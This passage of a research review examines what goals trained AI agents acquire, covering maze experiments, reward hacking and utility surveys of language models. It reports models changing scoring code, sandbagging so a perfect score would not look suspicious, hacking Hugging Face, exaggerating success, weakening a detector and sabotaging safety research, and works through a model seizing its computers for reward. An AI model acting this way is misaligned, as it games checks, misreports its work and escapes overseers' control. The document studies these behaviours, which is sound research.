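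In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. It has 57 adjustable parameters in total for all 298 agents. Given only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of cases, or 79% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training did much worse. A version that used both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model, so what an agent had trained on mattered more overall than when it had trained on it.

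### A mixture of features

These agents do not seem to maximize one kind of thing. The agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross had several separate attractions of different strengths, and an object's overall appeal was roughly their sum.

Brown and Young measured how well that description predicts, using an error measure on which random guessing scores 0.368. Giving each agent a separate value for each of the 24 objects reduces the error to 0.092, the lowest that any scoring system of this kind can reach. Giving it values for only the ten features and adding them up reduces the error to 0.125, which is about 88% of the possible improvement.

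The rest might come from combinations that an agent values more or less than the sum of their parts, such as a particular liking for red crosses. It might also come from having 24 adjustable numbers per agent instead of ten. Brown and Young added interactions between features to a simple version of their model, which reduced its error from 0.177 to 0.161. But that also gave the model many more adjustable numbers, and its error was still higher than the 0.151 of their main model, which had no interactions. There may be some structure beyond a weighted sum, but the sum accounts for most of the behaviour.

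The sum is over the features of a single object, not over separate objects, so it is not an additive count. The experiments never test for a count, because each episode ends when the agent reaches its first object.

Suppose one agent values every red cross equally, so that U = n, where n is the number of red crosses it reaches. Another values only the first, so that U = min(n, 1). In a maze with a red cross and a blue ring, both go to the red cross. They would make the same choice in all 276 test environments, and so would an agent with U = ln(1 + n). The researchers could not learn how value grows with quantity by testing more pairs.

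A small change to the game could test whether the agent's goal is a simple count of objects or a more structured preference. The episode would continue after the agent reached the first object, and the agent would choose between a path with one red cross and a path with three blue rings. By varying the numbers, the researchers could find how many rings were worth as much as one cross, and whether that number changed as the agent collected more objects. They would need to train the agents on longer episodes first, because otherwise the agents might not know what to do after reaching an object.

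### Cheese and the corner

Researchers can supplement experiments on behaviour by looking inside the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied an agent that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

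Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context. They found eleven channels that track where the cheese is. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern across the image. By changing the activity in these eleven channels, they could partly control where the agent went.

Alex Turner, who worked on the study, also showed that the two drives can be adjusted separately. The researchers recorded how the network's activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting that difference from the network's activity made the agent ignore the cheese. Adding a similar quantity for the corner drew the agent there, and the two changes worked fairly well together. This would be hard to explain if the agent had a single goal.

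Not all of this machinery may represent goals. A channel that tracks the cheese might only encode where the cheese is, in which case changing it would give the agent a wrong location without changing its goal. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a later analysis of the same network, found channels near the end of the network's image processing that indicate which way to go. When the cheese was outside the top right area, these channels often indicated the way to that area instead of the way to the cheese. The agent could have a second goal of reaching that area, or its navigation system could be failing in unfamiliar mazes.

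An agent's choices can depend on context even if its values don't. Suppose an agent values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 9, and loses 0.1 for each step it takes. It goes to the cheese unless the cheese is more than ten steps further away than the corner. The researchers' statistics suggest that the real agent responds to both the length of the path to the cheese and the straight-line distance to it, even though it can see the whole maze. A follow-up by Peli Grietzer found that, of the four maze properties that had seemed to predict the agent's choice, two were clearly real influences, one had only weak evidence behind it, and one was a statistical artifact.

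### From toy agents to capable systems

These experiments show that correct rewards can leave an agent with a goal its designers did not intend. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to demonstrate the failure. The successful fixes relied on adding training levels where the two goals called for different behavior, which is easy when the researchers have chosen both goals.

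Every agent in these experiments pursued something with an obvious link to its training, such as keys, yellow things or the right-hand end of a level. No agent developed a goal like Carlsmith's "maximize hydrogen". This is mild evidence that unintended goals are usually built from whatever was prominent in training. But a maze agent could not have adopted the hydrogen goal because it has no concept of hydrogen, whereas a language model has concepts of many things that never mattered to its reward.

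The persistence of old values may be more relevant to large systems, because developers also train those in several stages. If the pattern holds, a later stage would add to what the system already values, and might teach it less than expected where an earlier value already produces the right behaviour. However, Brown and Young tested only one kind of network and one training method, with at most two stages and one training run per agent. A language model also starts reinforcement learning knowing far more than a randomly initialized maze agent.

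A mixture of values in a small agent is also weak evidence against Ngo's prediction that a more intelligent system would merge its values through reflection. The experiments show only what values an AI might have before it starts to reflect.

The experiments provide the least evidence about appetite, or how much it takes to satisfy a goal, because most of the games end after one object and Keys and Chests has only a handful of keys. One of Shah and colleagues' examples suggests a goal that is easy to satisfy, although it involves a large language model, Gopher, and no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown numbers, in which the computer asks for each number and then answers. Given a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher output "What's 6?" before answering. The goal that fits this behaviour is to ask the user at least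 one question.

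## Reward hacking and what it suggests about goals

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Some training environments, unlike most of the games in the experiments on small agents, let an agent earn the same reward repeatedly, and some agents have repeated one small act indefinitely instead of finishing the task. Language models also reward hack, usually by cheating on the tests that check their work. They often know that their users don't want this, so their cheating is better evidence about goals than a game-playing agent's mistakes.

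### Rewards that add up over time

A reinforcement learning agent can get a reward at every step, and training strengthens each action according to the rewards that follow it. Researchers call the total of those rewards the return. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from an AI safety group on AIs that want whatever training selects for, gives the usual formula:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

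Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose an agent can finish its task for a single reward of 50, or earn 1 per step until it finishes. It gets the highest return by never finishing.

The best-known case is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted it to complete laps quickly, so they rewarded it for hitting targets along the way. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without completing a lap. In a 1998 experiment, an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal. Andrew Ng and colleagues published a remedy the following year. In its simplest form, the agent loses as much reward for moving away from the goal as it gains for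 moving closer. Ignoring discounting, the rewards over a full circle then add up to zero.

A faulty reward function can be learned as well as written by hand. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using reward functions that another program had learned from people's judgements. In one game, Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once. The learned reward function also rewarded being at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

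Before discounting, the total reward in these games adds up the rewards from each moment, much as a simple count adds up objects. This describes the reward and the behaviour it favours, but the boat may have learned only which movements to make, with nothing in its network representing points or targets.

### A small reward in the wrong place

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) reduces the problem to an environment with three states. The agent can move or stay, and its score is its average reward per step over an endless run.

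| State | True reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | reaches the intermediate step with probability ε, otherwise remains | remains |
| Intermediate step | −1 | reaches the final goal | remains |
| Final goal | M | returns to the common state | returns to the common state |

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. If an agent always moves, it waits an average of 100 steps in the common state, then spends one step at the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the highest possible average.

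Now suppose the designers train the agent on a proxy reward that is correct except at the intermediate step, where the reward is 1 instead of −1. This error looks harmless because the step is on the way to the goal and the reward for reaching the goal is still 20 times as large.

| What the agent does | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves | 21/102, about 0.21 | 19/102, about 0.19 |
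| Stays at the intermediate step | 1 | −1 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |

Staying at the intermediate step earns almost five times as much proxy reward as the intended behaviour, and it has the worst possible true average. A much smaller error would have the same effect, because any proxy reward above 20/101 (about 0.2, or 1% of the reward for the final goal) is enough to keep the agent there.

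The result depends on the agent being able to collect the same reward repeatedly. If the proxy gave a reward of 1 for reaching the intermediate step and nothing for staying there, an agent that stayed would average zero, so it would move on. Capping the reward from any one source would therefore fix this example without anyone finding the correct reward.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about the same environment. They distinguish a state's reward, which the agent gets immediately, from its value, which includes the rewards it leads to later. The intermediate step has a low reward but a high value. Their Theorem 1 concerns proxies that blend the two, up to a change of scale. For any minimum share of value in the blend, however small, every policy that maximizes the proxy has a true average of −1 if the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state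 is low enough. With M at 20 and ε at 0.01, a weight of about 6% on value is enough.

Such blends are easy to produce by accident, because people choose things for what they lead to. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an AI might conclude that she likes the taste and cook more vegetables, when it should have looked for healthier ice cream. Marklund and colleagues show that a common method of learning rewards can learn the value function in place of the reward function. This happens when people compare single steps by their long-run value, but the method treats those comparisons as being about immediate reward.

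The theorem covers only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to occupy. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It earns reward each time a patient resists an urge for a minute, and no more once the patient is cured, so it keeps setting one-minute exercises.

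Training an AI on a proxy for complicated human wishes could give it a repetitive goal, even if simple goals are not inherently more likely. For this to happen, the proxy has to reward something repeatable and the AI has to adopt that thing as a goal. An AI can also adopt a repetitive goal that was never rewarded, as in Keys and Chests, where the agent collected useless keys although only chests earned reward.

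### Cheating by language models

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cheating that a lack of understanding can't explain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes changed the scoring code or looked up the answer that a scoring program had already computed. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a large set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks it eventually happened in every run. METR thinks cheating may have been more common on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

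After o3 produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On one task, o3 cheated in 80% of 20 runs, and the rate was still 80% when the prompt told it not to cheat. The rate was 70% when the prompt described the work as helping researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, although o3 may not have believed this. People who did METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in a similar way.

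A year later, the problem was large enough to distort measurements of what models can do. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run with the same software. METR estimates how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

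*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects other cases from the same year. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark, and the reviewing model judged that 63% of the successes came from retrieving a known solution. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. The research group Transluce found that coding agents in ordinary use also exaggerated their success and weakened the checks on their work.

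Some of the newest models cheat far less. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports December results from the safety company Gray Swan: GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But a low rate has more than one possible cause. METR warned in 2025 that penalizing the cheating a monitor catches could teach models to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A model that wants high grades would also stop cheating wherever it expected to lose marks for it.

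System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, contain some evidence about what happens inside those models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several from Anthropic. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their work to suit. In about 5% of sampled training runs, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of grading but had not said so. A Claude Mythos model got unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

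### Habit, grade or total

This cheating has at least three possible explanations. A model might have a habit of exploiting scoring systems without having the score as a goal. Its goal might be a high grade on the current task, which can be fully satisfied if the grade has a maximum. Or its goal might be to get as much reward as possible, over as many tasks as it can get.

Training can't easily favour one of the three over the others, because all of them lead a model to cheat when cheating increases its reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* illustrates this with a coding AI whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. If some of the tests are wrong, an AI that cares only about passing the correct ones gets less reward than an AI that passes them all. Training then favours some unintended motive, but a pure desire for reward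 and a collection of narrower habits can earn equal reward. Selection may also be incomplete, because many current models probably never try some of the cheats that would have increased their reward, so training never strengthens them.

Several observations look most like habits. Nobody was training o3 during METR's tests, so its score earned it no reward. Yet on one task it often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour, but the attempts gained the model nothing. Habits can also be very odd. Rogero recounts how OpenAI rewarded a "Nerdy" personality with a scoring model that happened to favour mentions of mischievous creatures, after which several versions of ChatGPT constantly brought up goblins and gremlins. This habit is arbitrary enough to resemble a squiggle, but mentioning goblins is very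 different from planning to fill the world with them.

A model acting out of habit should keep behaving the same way when it learns that the grader wants something else, whereas a model that wants a good grade should change its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, to change what the copies believed. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

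Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were intermediate versions of o3, saved during capabilities training, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
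| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise at a similarly high rate before it read any documents, so the main change came from the belief that honesty would be rewarded. A fixed habit of cheating would not produce that change. To check that the method wasn't just measuring something about the documents, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it identified the right target each time.

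A newer model provides similar but weaker evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and the sentence may simply have reminded Fable 5.2 to behave well.

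Reward-seeking can also vary with context. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so a model might try to satisfy users in conversation but graders when it writes code. An Anthropic study found such a division between casual chats and more complex tasks. A model that learned to reward hack in training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Rogero reports that further training on human feedback removed this behaviour only from the chats.

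The Anthropic result is hard to explain if the model had only learned to want high scores, because sabotaging safety research doesn't necessarily raise a score. The remedy makes that explanation even less likely. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable reduced the spread to other bad behaviour, although the hacks still earned reward. So the model learned different things from the same rewarded act depending on whether the act broke a rule. Rogero notes that the remedy has gaps and that researchers poorly understand why it works. Still, the result suggests that training can instil something closer to a general attitude toward rules than to a desire for one quantity.

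How a more capable system behaves would depend on its motive. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that an AI with a coherent desire for reward would look for new ways to get it as its abilities grew, whereas one with only a collection of habits tuned to training would be unlikely to develop unprecedented strategies. Training may already have reinforced much of what OpenAI's models did in the July attacks, which at first look like a new strategy. Rogero reports that the models had spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system while training continued. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* judges current misalignment to be "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a desire to do well in training and evaluations.

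### One grade or a running total

If a model does want reward, how much it would do to get more depends on which reward it wants. Developers commonly give a language model a single reward at the end of a task, so it can't keep collecting reward within the task as the boat did by hitting targets over and over. If the grade is the fraction of tests passed, it can't exceed 1, and a model that cares only about this grade gains nothing more once full marks are certain. Its goal is like U = min(n, 10), the goal of the agent that wants ten paperclips.

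Capping each grade at 1 does not cap the sum of the grades. A model that aims for the highest total over all its tasks gains 1 from every further task it completes perfectly, so the total is a count of perfect grades. Such a model would seek more tasks and easier ones.

Suppose a model would average a grade of 0.9 over a million future tasks, but could instead try to seize the computers it runs on. If it succeeded, it could give itself a grade of 1 on a billion tasks, and if it failed, it would get nothing. With a 1% chance of success, trying would raise its expected total from 900,000 to 10 million but lower its expected grade on the current task from 0.9 to 0.01. The model would therefore try if its goal were to maximize the total, but not if its goal were only a high grade on the current task.

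Discounting can reverse that choice. If each task counts for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series of perfect grades is worth only 100, and about 63 of that comes from the first 100 tasks. Cooperating is then worth about 90 to the model, and trying to seize the computers is worth about 1. A running total can therefore grow linearly with the number of tasks or have steeply diminishing returns, depending on the discount rate.

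The boundary of a task can also be unclear. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. If a model treated its whole deployment as one episode, it would have more reason and much more time to take control of its reward. A grade with no upper limit would also change the goal. METR's software tasks have a maximum score of 1, but some of its research tasks reward speed, and one of o3's cheats made its program appear to run almost infinitely fast.

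The experiment with promises can't distinguish a desire for a high grade on the current task from a desire for the largest total, because breaking the promise raises both. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't even distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. A more informative experiment would give the model a choice between full marks on the current task and a lower grade followed by many extra graded tasks.

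| What drives the model | It learns that the grader wants something else | Full marks on this task or a lower grade and more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of cheating | cheats as before | no consistent preference |
| A high grade on this task | changes its behaviour | full marks now |
| The largest total | changes its behaviour | more tasks |

Redwood Research describes a related experiment, the "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training in an isolated container. An AI that wanted only its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it expected developers to respond by never deploying it, while an AI that wanted future reward would have a reason to refuse. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, which it might not if developers have often tested it with false scenarios.

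*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, an essay on how far ahead a reward-seeking AI would look, tentatively puts 55% on AIs that want reward only in the current episode. It puts the other 45% on AIs that also want reward for other runs of the same model, and more than half of that on AIs that would hide this during training. Training discourages the wider goal when helping another run lowers the current run's reward, as it might when several copies share a coding project. But people usually refer to an AI by its model name, so a model might learn to think of all its copies as itself. In one transcript, a model trained by researchers to reward hack was working on a reward-hacking detector, and it weakened the detector even though its own work would never be checked by it.

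These estimates apply only to AIs that aim for reward. Guaranteeing such an AI the top score on a task might remove most of its reason to cheat if it aims only for a high score on that task, but would do little if it aims for the largest total reward.

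## Asking language models what they prefer

Researchers can ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers, and repeat the question thousands of times with different outcomes. They can also vary the amounts, which the maze experiments never did, for instance by asking the model to choose between saving one life and saving a hundred. If the answers reflect what the model would pursue, these surveys could show how the value it places on something grows with quantity.

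### Turning answers into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues used the standard method in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They showed a model two short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". This format is called forced choice because the model has no way to decline or express indifference. The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly, swapping the options half the time, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

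A statistical model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone devised in the 1920s converts these percentages into utilities. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies randomly from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the outcome with the higher utility wins each time. The probability of picking x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

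where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose every variance is 0.5, so the bottom of the fraction is always 1. If a model picks a kayak over a coffee mug 73% of the time, the kayak's mean must be about 0.6 higher, because Φ(0.6) is 0.73. If it picks the mug over $10 in 79% of cases, the mug's mean must be about 0.8 above that of the $10. The kayak's mean should then be about 1.4 above that of the $10, and the model should pick the kayak over the money 92% of the time. If it does, one set of numbers describes all three choices. Researchers fit the means and variances to the sampled pairs, then check how well they predict pairs left out of the fit.

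The randomness of the model's answers sets the unit of this scale. A gap of 0.6 between two things measures how often the model picks one over the other, which may not reflect how much more it values the one it picks more often.

### One ranking for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. In the later conference version of their paper, they report that GPT-4o's fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of its held-out choices. The same procedure scored 50.3% on answers generated at random.

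A newer model gave similar results. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 to compare every pair of 144 classroom scenarios ten times. The model's preferences were free of cycles in 99.78% of sampled triples, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of its preferences.

Brown and Young's maze agents also had mostly consistent preferences, so consistency alone doesn't require anything sophisticated. The survey is more notable for the range of outcomes that one ranking can cover, including owning a horse, working as a fry cook at McDonald's, a national carbon tax, an asteroid impact and Japanese citizenship for AIs.

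It is more natural to think that the models have many values than that they want only something like squiggles, since nothing in their ranking of the 500 outcomes points to a single hidden purpose. But a paperclip maximizer could also rank all 500, according to how much each would help it make paperclips. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models do value some things for what they lead to. They tested 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings. In larger models, the utility of a starting point more closely matched its chances of leading to the better ending.

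The survey gives no evidence about whether those values interact. Each question compares one outcome with another, so the answers can't show whether a kayak is worth more to a model that also gets a paddle. Researchers would have to offer combinations to find out.

To see whether models use their utilities outside the survey format, the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many options, but the models often named something else, and they were still only answering questions.

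### The logarithm of a hundred lives

The result that bears most on a goal's shape came from questions about quantity. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different amounts of the same good, such as lives saved in a particular country or years of healthy life for a particular person. They then fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

U(N) = a ln N + b

They report that this curve often fits very well. Taken literally, it means that returns diminish steeply. Every tenfold increase adds the same utility, a × ln 10, so going from 10 lives to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step saves ten times as many people. A 50/50 gamble between saving 1 life and saving 100 has an expected utility halfway between the two, which equals the utility of saving 10. The model should therefore accept 10 lives for certain in place of the gamble, whereas an agent that simply counted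 lives would want at least 50.5.

If an AI valued everything this way, it would behave very differently from a squiggle maximizer. It would always want more, but it would rarely risk losing what it already had. There are several reasons to doubt that the curve shows an AI valuing everything this way.

The researchers tried only a logarithmic curve for quantity, although they compared two curves when they studied how models value delayed rewards. They also dropped any good for which the logarithm's mean squared error exceeded 0.05, a typical error of about 0.22 on a scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3. This suited their purpose of calculating how much of one good a model would exchange for another, but it removed the goods that would count most strongly against a logarithmic curve. A close fit over the amounts in the survey also doesn't show what happens beyond them, where a satiable goal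 would level off and a logarithm would keep rising.

A more basic problem is that the measurement depends on randomness in the model's answers. Choices between guaranteed amounts of one good reveal only the order in which the model ranks them. Utility functions of N, ln N and N² all rank a hundred lives above ten, so the differences in utility between amounts have to be inferred from how consistently the model chooses.

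An agent could value every life equally, so that U = N, but misjudge every number by a random percentage. It would confuse 1,000 with 1,100 as often as 100 with 110. When it compared N lives with M lives, it would in effect compare ln N with ln M, with some noise added to each. Its choices would follow Thurstone's formula exactly, with μ equal to ln N. The survey would therefore find a logarithmic curve even though the agent's goal is an additive count.

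Comparing different goods does not solve this. Suppose an agent counts a goat as 1 and a cow as 3. It is indifferent between three goats and one cow, and between thirty goats and ten cows. An agent with utility ln(G) for G goats and ln(3C) for C cows is indifferent between the same options, as long as each option contains only one kind of animal.

Real answers may not follow Thurstone's formula closely either. A critic who reran the released code found that the fitted utilities sometimes put $600,000 above $800,000, although in the critic's experience models choose the larger sum when asked directly. If a model always picks the larger sum, the formula requires a wide gap between the two. The curve must then be flat largely because the model is less sure when it compares money with unrelated things.

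A flat curve also makes modest preferences look enormous. The paper's most widely quoted finding is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Suppose the slope a is 0.3 and the variances are 0.5, as before. Multiplying the number of lives by ten then adds only 0.3 × 2.3, or about 0.69, to their utility. A model that picks one Japanese life over one American life 75% of the time would show the same gap in utility. That would still be a troubling bias, but a milder one than the ten-to-one ratio suggests.

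### Gambles over tokens and dollars

Choices between gambles can show whether a model values a good linearly or logarithmically, even if its sense of quantity is noisy. Mazeika and colleagues included some lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They found that in more capable models, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. But they report an average error over many lotteries, which doesn't show whether a logarithmic utility predicts choices between gambles over amounts of one good.

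In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested such gambles by giving models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They found the sure amount at which each model switched. The sure amounts rose one token at a time, so a switching point of about 9.5 means the model compares averages. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. An agent with U = ln(1 + n) would switch at about 3.6. On this test, the newer models chose almost exactly as an agent with an additive count of tokens as its goal would.

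The likely reason is that they calculate the average payoff and pick the larger number. Older GPT models came closer to 9.5 when they could reason before answering or see all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models and also found that, with a prize of $10, the models often treated the choice as a maths problem with a correct answer. Differences between models appeared only when the prize reached about $1,000.

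Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the stakes, using gambles that yielded either half or one and a half times their average payoff. The table shows the share of that average an agent would give up for certainty. The first three rows are calculated, and the rest are measured.

| | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Linear value | 0% | 0% |
| Logarithm of the payoff | 13% | 13% |
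| Logarithm of total wealth, with $100,000 saved | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | under 4% | under 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

If utility were the logarithm of the payoff, a model would be equally cautious at every scale, and none of the frontier models were. Their caution grew with the stakes, as it would for a person with some savings, to whom $10 makes no difference but $10 million makes a large one. At the largest stakes, Sonnet 5 was more cautious than a logarithm implies. Its 24% is close to what U = −1/n would produce, and that curve approaches an upper limit as n grows.

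This pattern may reflect people's finances more than the models' own preferences. Fish and colleagues began their lottery prompts with "Can I get your advice on something?" and asked which option the user should choose. Offered a 1% chance of $10 million or a certain $30,000, Claude Opus 5 recommended the certain payment, although the gamble was worth $100,000 on average. It pointed out that the user would almost certainly win nothing and couldn't repeat the gamble. That is sensible advice for most people, and an AI that wanted as many squiggles as possible could also give it.

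Some models choose differently depending on who receives the payoff. In the token game, Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 when it chose for itself and at 7.76 when it chose for a person, while Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 and 7.98, respectively. GPT-5.6 switched at 9.50 regardless of the recipient. It also switched at 9.50 when Mikaelson and colleagues told it that the tokens would determine how many extra GPU cores (the processors that run AI models) it would receive. Opus 5 became more cautious in that version. An agent that valued computing power linearly would behave as GPT-5.6 did, but so would one that did the arithmetic without caring about GPUs.

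A model can refuse a gamble for reasons other than diminishing returns. In another scenario, the model chose between a guaranteed number of decisions per 100 that it could make without human review and a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. The gamble's average is 45, and an agent with logarithmic utility would value it at about 28. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash worked out the average and chose the gamble over a guaranteed 34. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 over the gamble and wrote, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake". Diminishing returns aren't needed to explain that answer, since Opus 5 rejected the idea that more autonomy was better. The researchers caution that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice.

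Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they did not separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values each extra unit. The expected-utility framework in this report treats the two as the same, but a person might refuse a gamble because they dislike uncertainty, even if a second million would be as useful to them as the first.

Other researchers have fitted utility curves to lottery choices. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) considers many families of curve, including linear, power and logarithm-like ones, a comparison missing from the survey of quantities. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory, the leading psychological account of how people choose under risk, captured the choices of the small model Gemma-2-9B, so some models may not fit any standard curve.

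### Three questions, three curves

Researchers can also ask a model how good an amount of money would feel, without offering a choice. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) had models rate gains and losses from £0.20 to £12, one at a time. The researchers fitted power curves, in which the rating is proportional to the amount raised to some exponent. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, and an exponent near 0 means the amount hardly affects the rating.

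Curved functions fit clearly better than straight lines for all nine models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The curves' exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At 0.37, twice the money is worth about 1.3 times as much, and at 0.01 it is worth less than 1% more. The usual human estimate is about 0.88, at which twice the money is worth about 1.8 times as much, but that figure comes from people's choices, so the comparison is loose.

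So models can seem almost indifferent to quantity when they rate feelings, but seem to value it roughly logarithmically when they compare outcomes and linearly when they choose between small gambles. These studies used different models and goods, which may explain some of the difference. But an agent with one settled way of valuing quantity should give compatible answers to all three kinds of question, and it would be hard to say which curve describes a model's preferences.

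Studies of risk support the same conclusion. Fish and colleagues compared three measures in the 29 models that answered capably and consistently enough: answers to lottery questions, answers to personality surveys about things like skydiving, and advice on real people's dilemmas, such as whether to change careers. Survey answers predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery answers did not. The same was true of people and the advice they preferred. A curve fitted to lottery choices may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model handles risk elsewhere, even within a conversation.

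*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) does find stable attitudes that differ from model to model. This is compatible with the other results if a model is consistent within one type of task. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly identical answers to the token gamble however the researchers worded it, but became more cautious as the dollar stakes rose.

### Order, wording and the task at hand

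Critics of *Utility Engineering* have questioned whether the forced answers are preferences at all, partly because the answers can depend on the order of the options. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a car and $3,000 in both orders, it picked "A" each time. It consistently picked the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. They conclude that always picking "A" is how the model shows indifference when it has to choose. They found that treating such pairs as ties made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

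That is a good defence of the ranking, but it adds to the doubts about the scale. A model with a stronger bias toward picking "A" would produce more ties, which would push the fitted utilities closer together. The shape of the value curve could then depend partly on that bias.

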